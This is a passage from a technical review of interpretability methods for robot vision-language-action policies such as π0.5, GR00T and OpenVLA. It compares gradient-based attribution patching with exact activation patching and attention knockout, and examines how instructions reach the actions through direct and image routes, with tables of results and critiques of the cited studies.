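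In GR00T, replacing the object's name in the instruction with the name of an absent object ("trombone") had almost the same estimated effect as replacing it with a synonym ("platter"). A policy that uses the noun to find the object should respond much more to the first change. However, Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy showed that most of these tasks can be solved without the instruction, so training may have done little to teach GR00T to use the noun.

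Wulff and Cangelosi's exact patching, like their estimates, found that the early layers mattered most. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), another patching study, instead reports that information reaches the action modules of π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot through a narrow band of middle to late cross-attention layers. The results may be compatible, because the second study also traced information from the image, but they leave it unclear where the instruction has its main effect in π0.5.

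### Where the two methods disagree

Wulff and Cangelosi correlated the gradient estimates with the exact effects:

| Model and changes included | Pearson | Spearman (ranks) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, all changes | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5, all changes | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Their p-values imply about 98 data points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5, each presumably one layer under one kind of change. If the 63 points were independent, a measured correlation of 0.089 would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.16 and 0.33, so a strong relationship is unlikely. The GR00T result shows that the estimate can rank effects almost exactly as patching does, but the sizes could still be wrong, since doubling every estimate would leave both correlations the same.

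In π0.5, the gradient estimate was too small for most layers. The worst disagreement was for reversed directions in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013. Exact patching found effects between −0.05 and −0.35, which are at least 38 times as large and have the opposite sign. By the formula above, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation brings the prediction closer to the demonstration, as it should in a layer that carries the word "left", but a researcher with only the gradient estimates would have dismissed all four layers.

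Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear approximation gets worse with more nonlinear layers between the patch and the output. This fits the large errors they saw in the earliest layers, but not the one in layer 14. They also suggest a threshold or saturation effect that only reversed directions trigger. They tested neither explanation. One test is to move the activation from its corrupted value to its clean value in ten small steps. If there is a threshold, the score would stay flat and then change suddenly.

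The only related check was to leave out the reversed directions. This raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so reversed directions are only part of the problem.

A third explanation concerns negative estimates in some of the last layers of both models. Wulff and Cangelosi propose that later layers partly compensate for corrupted input, as researchers have observed in language models, so corruption can sometimes improve the prediction. They did not test this either, and it conflicts with their formula, which gives a positive value when corruption improves the prediction. In one passage they describe the effect as the result of inserting the corrupted activation, which would reverse all the signs.

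The squared error may also contribute to the disagreement. Let $r$ be the difference between the predicted and target velocity in the corrupted run, and $J$ the derivative of the velocity with respect to the activation. Even if the velocity responds perfectly linearly, the exact effect is

$$\lVert r + J\delta\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = 2\,r^\top J\delta + \lVert J\delta\rVert^2,$$

and attribution patching gives only the first term on the right. Suppose the target velocity is 1, the corrupted run predicts 0 and the clean activation restores the prediction to 1. The error falls from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1, but the estimate is −2.

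The missing term is never negative, so exact patching should give a higher value than the estimate, but in the four layers of π0.5 exact patching gave a much lower value. If the signs follow the formula, the network must respond nonlinearly there. If the signs are reversed, the squared error alone could make the patching value lower. Repeating the comparison with a component of the velocity as the score would avoid the problem.

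### Limits of the robot study

Even the exact results cannot show whether the policies understood their instructions, because the score measures error against the original demonstration. When "left" becomes "right", a policy's error grows whether it correctly heads for the plate on the right or becomes confused. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and propose running whole episodes or using new target movements for the changed instructions. The distinction matters because the policies in *Encoded but Not in Control* that kept going for the original target still had recoverable information about the new one in their activations.

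Wulff and Cangelosi also used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to test by activation patching. A layer whose estimate was wrongly close to zero was therefore less likely to be tested, so the comparison may have missed some of the worst errors.

It is also unclear why the estimate worked for GR00T and failed for π0.5. GR00T's action module receives the instruction through separate cross-attention layers, while π0.5's action module shares attention with the language model. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that the result is linked to this difference in architecture, but the two policies also have different vision-language models.

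### Known causes of error

Nanda expected the linear estimate to work best for small changes. In GPT-2 Small, it was poor for the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds its output to) and for the first feed-forward layer, but good for attention outputs. Wulff and Cangelosi patched attention outputs, so their choice of activation does not obviously explain the failure in π0.5.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two causes of missed effects in language models. The first is saturated attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient with respect to its queries and keys is close to zero, even if the patch would move the weight elsewhere. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows:

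$$\text{estimate} = \big(\alpha^{\text{patched}} - \alpha^{\text{original}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial \alpha}.$$

For all queries and keys together, this adds less compute than two forward passes. It would not have changed Wulff and Cangelosi's estimates, because they patched the attention output, which is computed after the attention weights.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose an activation has a direct effect of 1.0 on the score and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then average the absolute values of the estimates. With 32 layers, a simple implementation takes 32 extra backward passes, which use more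 compute than patching all 32 layers exactly.

They recommend confirming the highest-ranked components with exact patching, which exposes any false alarms. Missed components are harder to find, so they patch random groups of low-ranked components and calculate an upper limit on any effect that could remain undetected.

### Newer corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the whole network responds after the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature of the final score (0.04). They therefore compute the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass for each component. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

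They tested this on tasks such as completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". These are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
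| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well for names in two of the models but did little for factual recall. A single step made the results for Pythia much worse.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates:

$$R = \frac{\lvert\delta^\top H\delta\rvert}{2\,\lvert\delta^\top\nabla M\rvert}.$$

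In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of those had estimates that were wrong by that much.

The correction can fail even when an estimate is flagged. In the earlier policy $a = \tanh(10(g-s))$ with the agent at 0, moving the goal from 1 to −1 changes the action by −2, but the gradient estimate is about −0.00000016. $R$ is 20, so the estimate is clearly flagged, yet the one-step correction gives only −0.0000035 and the five-step correction −0.57. If π0.5 has a sharp threshold for directions, the correction could fail there too.

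*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken halfway between the two activations were in most cases closer to exact patching than gradients taken at the starting point. The halfway gradient gives the exact effect for a squared error and a network that responds linearly, so it would be an easy first correction to try on Wulff and Cangelosi's score.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and needs the same number of passes. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The method treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so it leaves out any effect an instruction has by moving attention from one object to another. This could be a problem for robot policies.

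Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct gradient estimates by patching a representative sample of components and adding the sample's median error to the estimates for all the others. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the highest-ranked components exactly.

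The sample has to be representative, though. When they took the median from the highest-ranked components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall but raised it by 52% for the name task in one model.

Kramár, Rezaei Jafari, Zhang and their colleagues tested these corrections only on language models, and Wulff and Cangelosi used the uncorrected estimate. We therefore don't know whether any of the corrections would fix the estimates for π0.5.

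### When the estimate can replace patching

For whole layers of a robot policy's action module, exact patching is usually a better choice than gradient estimation. For 32 layers, it takes only about eight times as much compute, and less if the experimenter stores the vision-language model's output and reruns only the action module.

When there are thousands of heads or token positions, the gradient estimate can rank them if it passes a check on the same policy, with the same score and the same kind of instruction change. To check it, the experimenter patches the highest-ranked components and a random sample of the rest, then compares signs and ranks separately for each kind of change. If the gradient estimates and patching results disagree, as they did for reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate should not be used for that kind of change. Even when they agree, exact patching is needed to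 claim that an effect has a certain size or that a particular component does not use the instruction.

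## Attention readings checked by blocking connections

In attention knockout, an experimenter blocks chosen tokens from attending to others and measures how the actions change. This checks an attention reading more directly than activation patching does, because it removes the connections whose weights the attention map shows. Activation patching replaces a layer's output, which may mix information from many tokens.

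The experimenter adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\,+\,M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\,+\,M_{il}}}.$$

Setting $M_{ij}$ to a very large negative number makes the connection's weight zero, while setting it to zero leaves the connection unchanged. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Geva and colleagues' 2023 study of how language models recall facts.

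Blocking some connections strengthens the rest, because each token's weights still sum to one. Blocking an instruction that had 5% of the weight hardly changes the other weights, but blocking an attention sink that had 80% makes them five times as large. The network may then fail even though the sink carried no information.

Blocking connections in a single layer may have little effect, because tokens can pick up the same information in other layers. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore blocks them in every layer at once, in single layers, and in windows of three, five or seven adjacent layers. If blocking every layer ruins the policy but blocking any one window does not, the information probably passes through many layers.

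### The direct route and the image route

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action by two routes. Action tokens can attend to the instruction tokens directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have already attended to the instruction. Blocking attention to the instruction from action tokens closes the direct route, and blocking it from image tokens closes the image route. The attention mass that action tokens place on the instruction measures only the direct route.

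OpenVLA has no image route of this kind, because its image tokens come before the text and cannot attend to it. The text tokens can attend to the image, so blocking action tokens from attending to the text also removes visual information that the text tokens carry.

### Knockout results for π0.5 and OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues ran each version of π0.5 for 200 episodes per LIBERO suite, with the connections blocked in every layer:

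| Blocked connections | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action to instruction words | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Action to start marker and newline | 57.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Action to all text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Action to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
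| Between images and text, and action to all text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

The Goal suite is the most informative because a policy needs the instruction to do well there. When the experimenters blocked attention from the action tokens to the instruction words, π0.5 followed instructions as well as before, succeeding in 97% of episodes. When they instead blocked attention between images and text, success fell to 11.5%, close to chance. The information that reaches the action tokens through the image tokens is therefore enough for choosing the task in this suite, and a policy can depend completely on its goal even when its action tokens place no attention on the instruction words.

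Shi and colleagues conclude that a visual route to the action dominates π0.5 and limits the role of language. The Goal results don't support the claim about language. The action tokens attend to image tokens that already contain information from the instruction, so a policy can depend heavily on its image tokens because it depends on language.

A knockout needs controls because a large drop in performance may not come from losing the instruction. On the Long suite, blocking action tokens from attending to any of the text lowered performance by 54.5 points. Blocking only the instruction words lowered it by 7.5 points, while blocking only the start marker and the newline, which are the same for every task, lowered it by 36. These two tokens may be attention sinks, in which case blocking them disturbs all the other attention weights. They may also have stored information about the instruction,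 since they can attend to it in earlier layers. An experimenter could test this by replacing their activations with those from a run on a different instruction. If the tokens only act as sinks, the actions should hardly change.

The last row of the table gives results with both routes closed, which makes the trained policy goal-blind without retraining. The policy then scored 10.5% on the Goal suite, close to the 9.8% of the network that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions. On the Long suite, however, closing both routes gave 71.5%, while blocking only the exchange between images and text gave 0%. The policy can evidently complete most of the long tasks with no instruction, so a lack of instruction cannot explain the 0%. A more likely explanation is that the text tokens, cut off from the images, held unfamiliar activations that disrupted the action tokens unless the connection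 from text to action was also blocked. Shi and colleagues call a connection necessary only "under this defined intervention".

In OpenVLA, blocking the action tokens from attending to the whole prompt reduced success from 58.0–75.5% to zero in all four suites. Blocking only the newline changed success by less than five points in either direction. However, every version that blocked the instruction words also blocked the fixed question around them ("What action should the robot take to…"), so the drop to zero doesn't show how much OpenVLA depends on the instruction itself. With the action tokens blocked from the images, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of the Spatial episodes and 32.5% of the Object episodes, presumably because the text tokens carried information from the images. Blocking the prompt removes that image information too.

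When narrower bands of layers were blocked on the Long suite, π0.5's success fell to 4% if its action tokens could not read the images around the most vulnerable layer. Blocking the text at any one point in the network left success close to normal. OpenVLA had wider vulnerable regions.

### Attention on task objects and edited instructions

Shi and colleagues also measured where the action tokens' attention fell in the image during the long tasks. They used masks from the simulator to mark the robot and the objects relevant to the task:

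| Measure | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image attention on robot and task objects | 63% | 59% |
| Steps where the most attended patch is on either | 63% | 96% |
| Overlap of top 10% of patches with task objects | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Overlap of top 10% of patches with robot and task objects | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Shi and colleagues infer from the higher values in the last row that the models attend to the wider area where the robot and object interact, not just the object. But a larger area also overlaps more by chance. If the top 10% of patches were scattered at random, the overlap would be about 0.05 with a region covering 10% of the image and 0.08 with one covering 30%. The values are hard to compare without the chance level for each mask next to them.

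Attention also shifted during episodes. In a task to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5 attended more to the stove in the first half and more to the pot in the second. A goal-blind policy that had learned the same sequence of movements would probably show this shift too.

Painting over parts of the image showed a clearer difference between the two models than attention did. The share of attention on the robot and objects was nearly equal in both models. When the experimenters replaced the target object with background colour, average success across the four suites fell by 76 points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Painting over the whole robot lowered it by 56 points for π0.5 and 69 for OpenVLA, which eliminated almost all of OpenVLA's successes.

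To test language more directly, they replaced an object's name in seven instructions from the Long suite:

| Change in the instruction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce → ketchup | 55% | 60% |
| Butter → milk | 100% | 90% |
| Moka pot → frypan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl → white bottle | 90% | 30% |
| White mug, yellow and white mug → red coffee mug, yellow coffee mug | 80% | 70% |
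| Book → mug | 90% | 30% |
| White mug → red mug | 75% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the text has a limited effect and that the policy often keeps doing the original task. This conclusion holds only if success means completing the original task. In that case, a high success rate after the edit shows that the robot ignored the new word, as it mostly did for four of the seven instructions. Success rates for the other three fell by 45 to 60 points, so the wording mattered, but the robot could have gone for the new object or simply failed. The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 trials each, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

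### A target that moves

A robot can also respond to its instruction and still go to the wrong place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, testing six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, where the robot must put a named item in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object.

They made two kinds of change. In one, they kept the instruction and swapped the target with another object, so that something else stood in the target's usual place. In the other, they kept the scene and asked for a different object, chosen so that it was not standing in its own usual place. A robot could then go to the requested object, to the place where that object stood in training, or to the place where the scene's usual target stood. The table gives the share of first closes at each location:

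| Model | Target moved: old place | Target moved: target | New request: scene's usual place | New request: requested object's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly repeated the scene's usual movement whatever the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The three π models went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, which they call an instruction shortcut. Changing the instruction nearly always changed where these three models moved the arm, so any accurate measure of goal dependence should score them highly. Yet after a new request, π0 and π0-FAST never closed on the requested object, and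 π0.5 did so in only 2 of 200 episodes.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could still locate the named object. They measured attention from the tokens of the object's name to the image patches showing it, as a multiple of the attention to an average patch. After they moved the object, this ratio was 6.4 in π0.5, averaged over nine objects, and between 0.8 and 1.5 in the four other models they measured. When they named a different object in the scene, π0.5's ratio for the same patches fell to 1.3, so its attention depended on the name. The three π models share a vision-language model, PaliGemma, which also attends to the named object after a move. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this pattern after general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

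π0.5's attention followed the moved object, but its arm mostly went to the object's old location. This could be because the policy doesn't use the object's new location, or because something else in the network outweighs it.

### Opposite effects of the two routes

To decide between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by masking its connections in every layer, attention head and refinement step. They ran 200 episodes per condition with moved targets. They also confirmed that each mask blocked only the intended route. With the image route blocked, reordering the instruction's words did not change the image tokens' keys and values. With the direct route blocked, replacing the instruction's keys and values did not change the predicted actions.

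In two of the five tasks, the target was moved to where other tasks have their targets, so the arm might have gone there without locating the object. The counts of reaches below leave out those two tasks, but the total of 200 episodes still includes them, so the highest possible count is 120. The figures in parentheses also count reaches in those two tasks.

| Open routes | Reaches to moved target | First closes at old place | Completed tasks |
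|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 (43) | 119 | 15 |
| Direct only | 0 (6) | 112 | 5 |
| Image only | 64 (104) | 61 | 81 |
| Neither | 4 (11) | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 does use the object's location. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. The instruction therefore helped the arm find the target through the image route but sent it to the old place through the direct route.

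Even with both routes closed, and therefore no access to the instruction, the arm went to the old place in 86 episodes, so the scene alone accounts for part of this behaviour. With the image route closed, opening the direct route raised the number from 86 to 112. With the image route open, it raised the number from 61 to 119.

The larger change in behaviour did not show up in the attention readings. Closing the image route reduced the action tokens' attention to the moved target to 0.54 of its usual level in the median episode, and reaches also fell. Closing the direct route left that attention at 1.04 of its usual level, even though reaches rose from 29 to 64.

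Attention to the object's name would be no better a guide to how much the actions depend on the goal. Blocking action tokens from the name alone left the reaches at 30, while blocking them from the whole instruction raised them to 64. One possible reason is that the action tokens still got information about the name from other instruction tokens that had attended to it. The image route did depend on the name, since blocking image tokens from the name alone reduced the reaches to zero.

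In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 200 of 200 episodes with all connections intact and in 199 with the direct route closed. Testing only familiar scenes would therefore miss the importance of the direct route, which matters after a move because the two routes then lead to different places. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition, which reused some of the same starting states, gave similar results. Reaches fell from 35 to 0 or rose to 71, depending on which connections were blocked.

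The routes' roles differ between models. With the direct route blocked, π0's gripper first closed at the old place in 198 of 200 runs, compared with 197 before. Blocking the image route reduced this to 126, but the arm mostly went to another familiar place instead. Zhang and colleagues also changed only the object's name and measured how much each image token's keys and values changed. In π0.5, the keys of tokens showing the named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those in the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. The image route in π0 therefore carries the instruction to the image tokens without singling out the object.

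### Adjusting the routes separately

Zhang and colleagues turned these findings into a way to steer the policy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). At each refinement step, π0.5 predicts a velocity $v$ for the noisy actions. PSG predicts it twice more, once with the main camera's tokens blocked from the object names and once with the action tokens blocked from the instruction. The differences estimate each route's effect:

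$$v_{\text{image}} = v - v_{\text{names blocked}}, \qquad v_{\text{direct}} = v - v_{\text{instruction blocked}}.$$

The method then replaces the velocity of the arm with

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{direct}},$$

and leaves the gripper's velocity alone. This amplifies the image route's effect and removes that of the direct route, without training or any outside information about where the object is.

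An existing method, CAG, instead compares the prediction with one made without any instruction and amplifies the difference. That treats the instruction's effect as a single total. These are the results for moved targets in all ten Object tasks, counting reaches in every task, and for the original LIBERO suites:

| Version | Reaches, target moved | Success, target moved | Success, original scenes |
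|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| With CAG | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
| With PSG | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |

For the alphabet soup, CAG reduced the number of reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Strengthening the whole instruction had also strengthened the shortcut. A single attention total has the same problem, because it adds up routes whose effects may oppose each other.

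Zhang and colleagues chose PSG's settings on tasks that partly overlap with those in the test. On episodes whose tasks and starting states were not used to choose the settings, PSG still raised the rate of reaching the target from 18.2% to 42.5%. Each of its two corrections also helped on its own. In another 200 episodes, the standard policy reached the target 42 times, compared with 89 when the image effect was amplified, 75 when the direct effect was removed, and 105 with both changes.

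Name attention predicted fairly well which objects would benefit from PSG. For the soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, an object's own name attracted more attention to it than any other object's name did, and PSG added 21 to 36 reaches out of 50. For the barbecue sauce, another object's name attracted more attention to it, and PSG added no reaches. On π0, where name attention stays near the image average, PSG raised reaches from 0 to only 6 of 500. Five objects are a small sample, but the attention reading was useful here because it was used only to check whether the network links the name to the right part of the image. It did not predict where the unmodified policy would go.

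### Language share

Gerigk and colleagues change the instruction and the scene separately and compare the effects, instead of adding up attention. They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks that differed in which bowl to pick up, and filmed each task from its own viewpoint, so a policy could identify the task from the viewpoint alone. In the test, they swapped the viewpoints. A policy that relies on the viewpoint rather than the instruction will then go for the wrong bowl.

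Let $h(o,\ell)$ be the average activation of the action tokens in the last layer for image $o$ and instruction $\ell$. The task axis $u$ is a vector of length one that points from the average activation for task B to that for task A, as seen in training. Two quantities measure movement along this axis:

$$S_L = \Big\langle \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[h(o,\ell_A) - h(o,\ell_B)\big],\, u\Big\rangle,$$

$$S_V = \Big\langle \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{o \in A}\,h(o,\ell) - \mathbb{E}_{o \in B}\,h(o,\ell)\big],\, u\Big\rangle.$$

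$S_L$ is the effect of swapping the instruction while the image stays the same, and $S_V$ is the effect of swapping the viewpoint while the instruction stays the same. The language share is

$$\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L| + |S_V|}.$$

If swapping the instruction moves the activations by 1 and swapping the viewpoint moves them by 3, the language share is 25%. Unlike attention mass, this measure includes every route from the instruction to the action tokens. Gerigk and colleagues compute it from the first frame of each recording with fixed noise, so they can track a policy during training without running new episodes.

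They also used knockout to find where the visual cue has its effect. In each layer, they blocked the action tokens from attending to one source at a time and measured whether the tokens' activations moved closer to the instructed task or to the task suggested by the viewpoint. In early layers, attention to the image consistently moved the activations towards the viewpoint's task. In SmolVLA, attention to language in later layers moved them back, but in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or reversed. Averaging attention over layers would hide this difference between early and later layers.

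Shifting a policy's attention from the image to language does not always stop it from following a visual cue. Gerigk and colleagues added a training penalty on attention from action tokens to image tokens, which raised the language share of attention above 90% in every model they tested. One version of SmolVLA, which had followed the visual cue in 45% of test episodes, stopped doing so, but π0 still followed it in 68% and π0.5 in 79%. They conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows.

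These results raise the same doubt about language share. If the reported share is the one defined above, the action tokens' activations on the first frame can respond mainly to language while the arm still follows the cue. The share uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether activations move in the right direction when the instruction changes. A policy that goes to the remembered location of whichever object the instruction names could also score highly.

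Their own remedy, task scrubbing, worked better for π0. It trains a small classifier to identify the task from the image tokens, and trains the visual part of the network to make this harder. The visual cue then becomes unreliable, and the policy learns to use the instruction. Over three training runs, the rate at which π0 followed the cue fell from 99% to 0%, and success with exchanged viewpoints rose from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, task scrubbing failed in one of the three runs.

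### Limits of knockout

Knockout tests whether the policy needs a connection, so it can miss a route that has a backup. In the unmoved scenes of Zhang and colleagues' repeat, π0.5 reached the target in 249 of 250 episodes with the direct route closed and in 213 with the image route closed. Either result alone could suggest that the instruction hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues did not close both routes in those scenes, but Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy had shown that the Object suite can be solved without any instruction. A knockout should therefore use scenes where the goal determines the right action and include a run with all known routes closed.

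Blocking connections also puts the network in states that did not occur in training, and Shi and colleagues warn against equating the resulting failures with those that occur naturally. General damage is unlikely to make a robot much better at reaching a moved object, so the rise from 29 to 64 reaches is stronger evidence than the fall to zero. The fall is still some evidence, because with the image route closed the arm went to the old place about as often as before and still usually grasped unmoved targets.

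An instruction can be replaced on one route instead of removed. Zhang and colleagues let π0.5's image tokens read the correct instruction while its action tokens read an instruction for a second object, and ran 50 episodes for each combination. When the target was the alphabet soup and it had been moved, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 episodes if the action tokens read the soup instruction. It did so in 9 episodes if they read the other instruction, and also in 9 if they read none, so the improvement did not depend on the text being absent.

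With orange juice as the target, the arm went to the second object's usual place in 16 episodes when this route carried the second object's instruction, and in none when it carried the juice instruction or no text. This is direct evidence that the text on this route can select a remembered location. However, only one of the two instructions in each task had this effect consistently, and the policy never saw two different instructions together in training.

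## From a single decision to a whole episode

The knockout studies ran whole episodes and recorded where the robot went, but most attributions are open-loop, so they describe one decision at a fixed state. The size of the goal input's effect on that decision can be a poor guide to how the episode ends, because the agent keeps acting afterwards.

Suppose a robot arm moves halfway to its target at every step. If a changed instruction pushes it 2 cm off course once, the error is 1 cm after the next step and less than 1 mm after five. A score taken at the altered step would be high, yet the arm arrives at the same place. If the changed instruction instead shifts every action by 1 mm in the same direction, the one-step score is 1 mm both for this arm and for one that replays a memorised movement. But the first arm settles 2 mm from its target, while the second is 10 cm off after 100 steps.

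The goal may also matter at only a few decisions. An agent in a corridor walks straight ahead whatever its destination, and needs its instruction only at the junction. If swapping the instruction changes the action completely (a score of 1) at five steps out of 100 and not at all at the others, the average score is 0.05. A policy that scores 0.05 at every step has the same average, but it may end up in the same room under every instruction.

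### Sampling states along an episode

Measuring a whole episode first requires choosing whether to use states from an expert's episodes or the agent's own. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy along recorded expert episodes, to exclude the errors that build up once an altered policy leaves the expert's path. Every policy then faces the same states, which makes comparisons fairer. But this leaves out the states an agent reaches after a mistake, where it may use its goal differently. Those states have to come from the agent's own episodes, including some run under another goal.

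Their interventional score blurs random parts of the image and measures how far the predicted action moves. If mask $k$ keeps part $i$, then $m_{k,i} = 1$, and if it blurs that part, $m_{k,i} = 0$. With $N$ masks that each keep a part with probability $p$, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the original action and $\hat a_k$ the action under mask $k$. This is roughly the average change over the masks that blur part $i$. Because each mask blurs other parts too, a part that the policy ignores still gets a positive score, equal on average to the mean change over all masks. Subtracting the average over masks that leave the part visible would remove this offset.

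Scoring one state with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction. Scoring every step of a 200-step episode would take about 17 minutes, so Zhang and colleagues score only every $s$-th step and interpolate between them. With $s = 10$, they would score steps 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the curve would miss any dependence on the goal that lasted only a step or two around step 15. Policies that plan several actions at once read their inputs only when they start a new block, so it makes sense to sample those steps. It also helps to add states where two goals clearly require different actions, as long as the measurer picks them before seeing any scores.

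A plot of the score against progress through the episode shows where the goal matters. The maximum score is worth reporting as well as the mean. Neighbouring steps in an episode are very similar, so 200 states from 200 episodes contain much more information than 200 states from four. Error bars should therefore be calculated from the variation between episodes, or between tasks if the conclusion is about tasks in general.

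One-step scores can still correlate with success. For π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring image parts that lay on irrelevant background or distracting objects. This share correlated with the success rate at −0.77. They tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring" and highlight the one with the strongest correlation. Eighteen of the tasks came from training and 23 were new, so familiarity could explain some of the correlation if the policy succeeds more and relies less on the background in familiar tasks. The score also covers only the image, so it can't be used to tell whether sensitivity to the goal predicts success.

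### Four navigation agents

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, adapted the interventional score to four agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. These agents choose between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, and they plan up to four such actions at a time. The score compares where the original and altered plans would take the agent:

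$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_j, \tilde x_j^k\big) + \lambda\,\angle\big(\varphi_j, \tilde\varphi_j^k\big)\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the number of planned actions, $x_j$ and $\varphi_j$ are the agent's position and heading after the $j$-th action, the tilde marks the altered plan, and $\lambda$ balances distance against angle. The score covers a few steps but is still open-loop, because the agent gets no new camera images along the way. Since the actions are discrete, the score is exactly zero whenever the plan stays the same, even if the action probabilities have changed.

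They compared this score with integrated gradients on 200 decisions. For each decision, they marked by hand the parts of the image that matter for choosing the next action, then calculated how much of each map's most salient area fell inside the marks:

| Agent | Top 1%, interventional | Top 1%, integrated gradients | Top 10%, interventional | Top 10%, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
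| CorrectNav | 66% | 52% | 52% | 46% |
| AwareVLN | 60% | 46% | 55% | 43% |
| DualVLN | 55% | 42% | 49% | 42% |
| NaVILA | 48% | 47% | 42% | 44% |

The interventional score agreed with the marks better than integrated gradients did for three of the agents. For NaVILA, the two were level in the top 1%, and integrated gradients were slightly ahead from the top 10% onwards. The table is hard to interpret without the exact share of the image that the marks cover, because a map of random scores would agree with the marks at that rate on average. The share must be at least 20%, since the marks covered 40% of the top half of AwareVLN's interventional maps.

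Agreement with human marks also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the marks show what a person would look at. If an agent steers by the edge of the carpet, a faithful map highlights the carpet and scores badly. A program that detects doors and stairs would score well without any access to the agent. Similarly, in the earlier deletion tests on navigation agents, removing the words that people had marked changed fewer decisions than removing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest.

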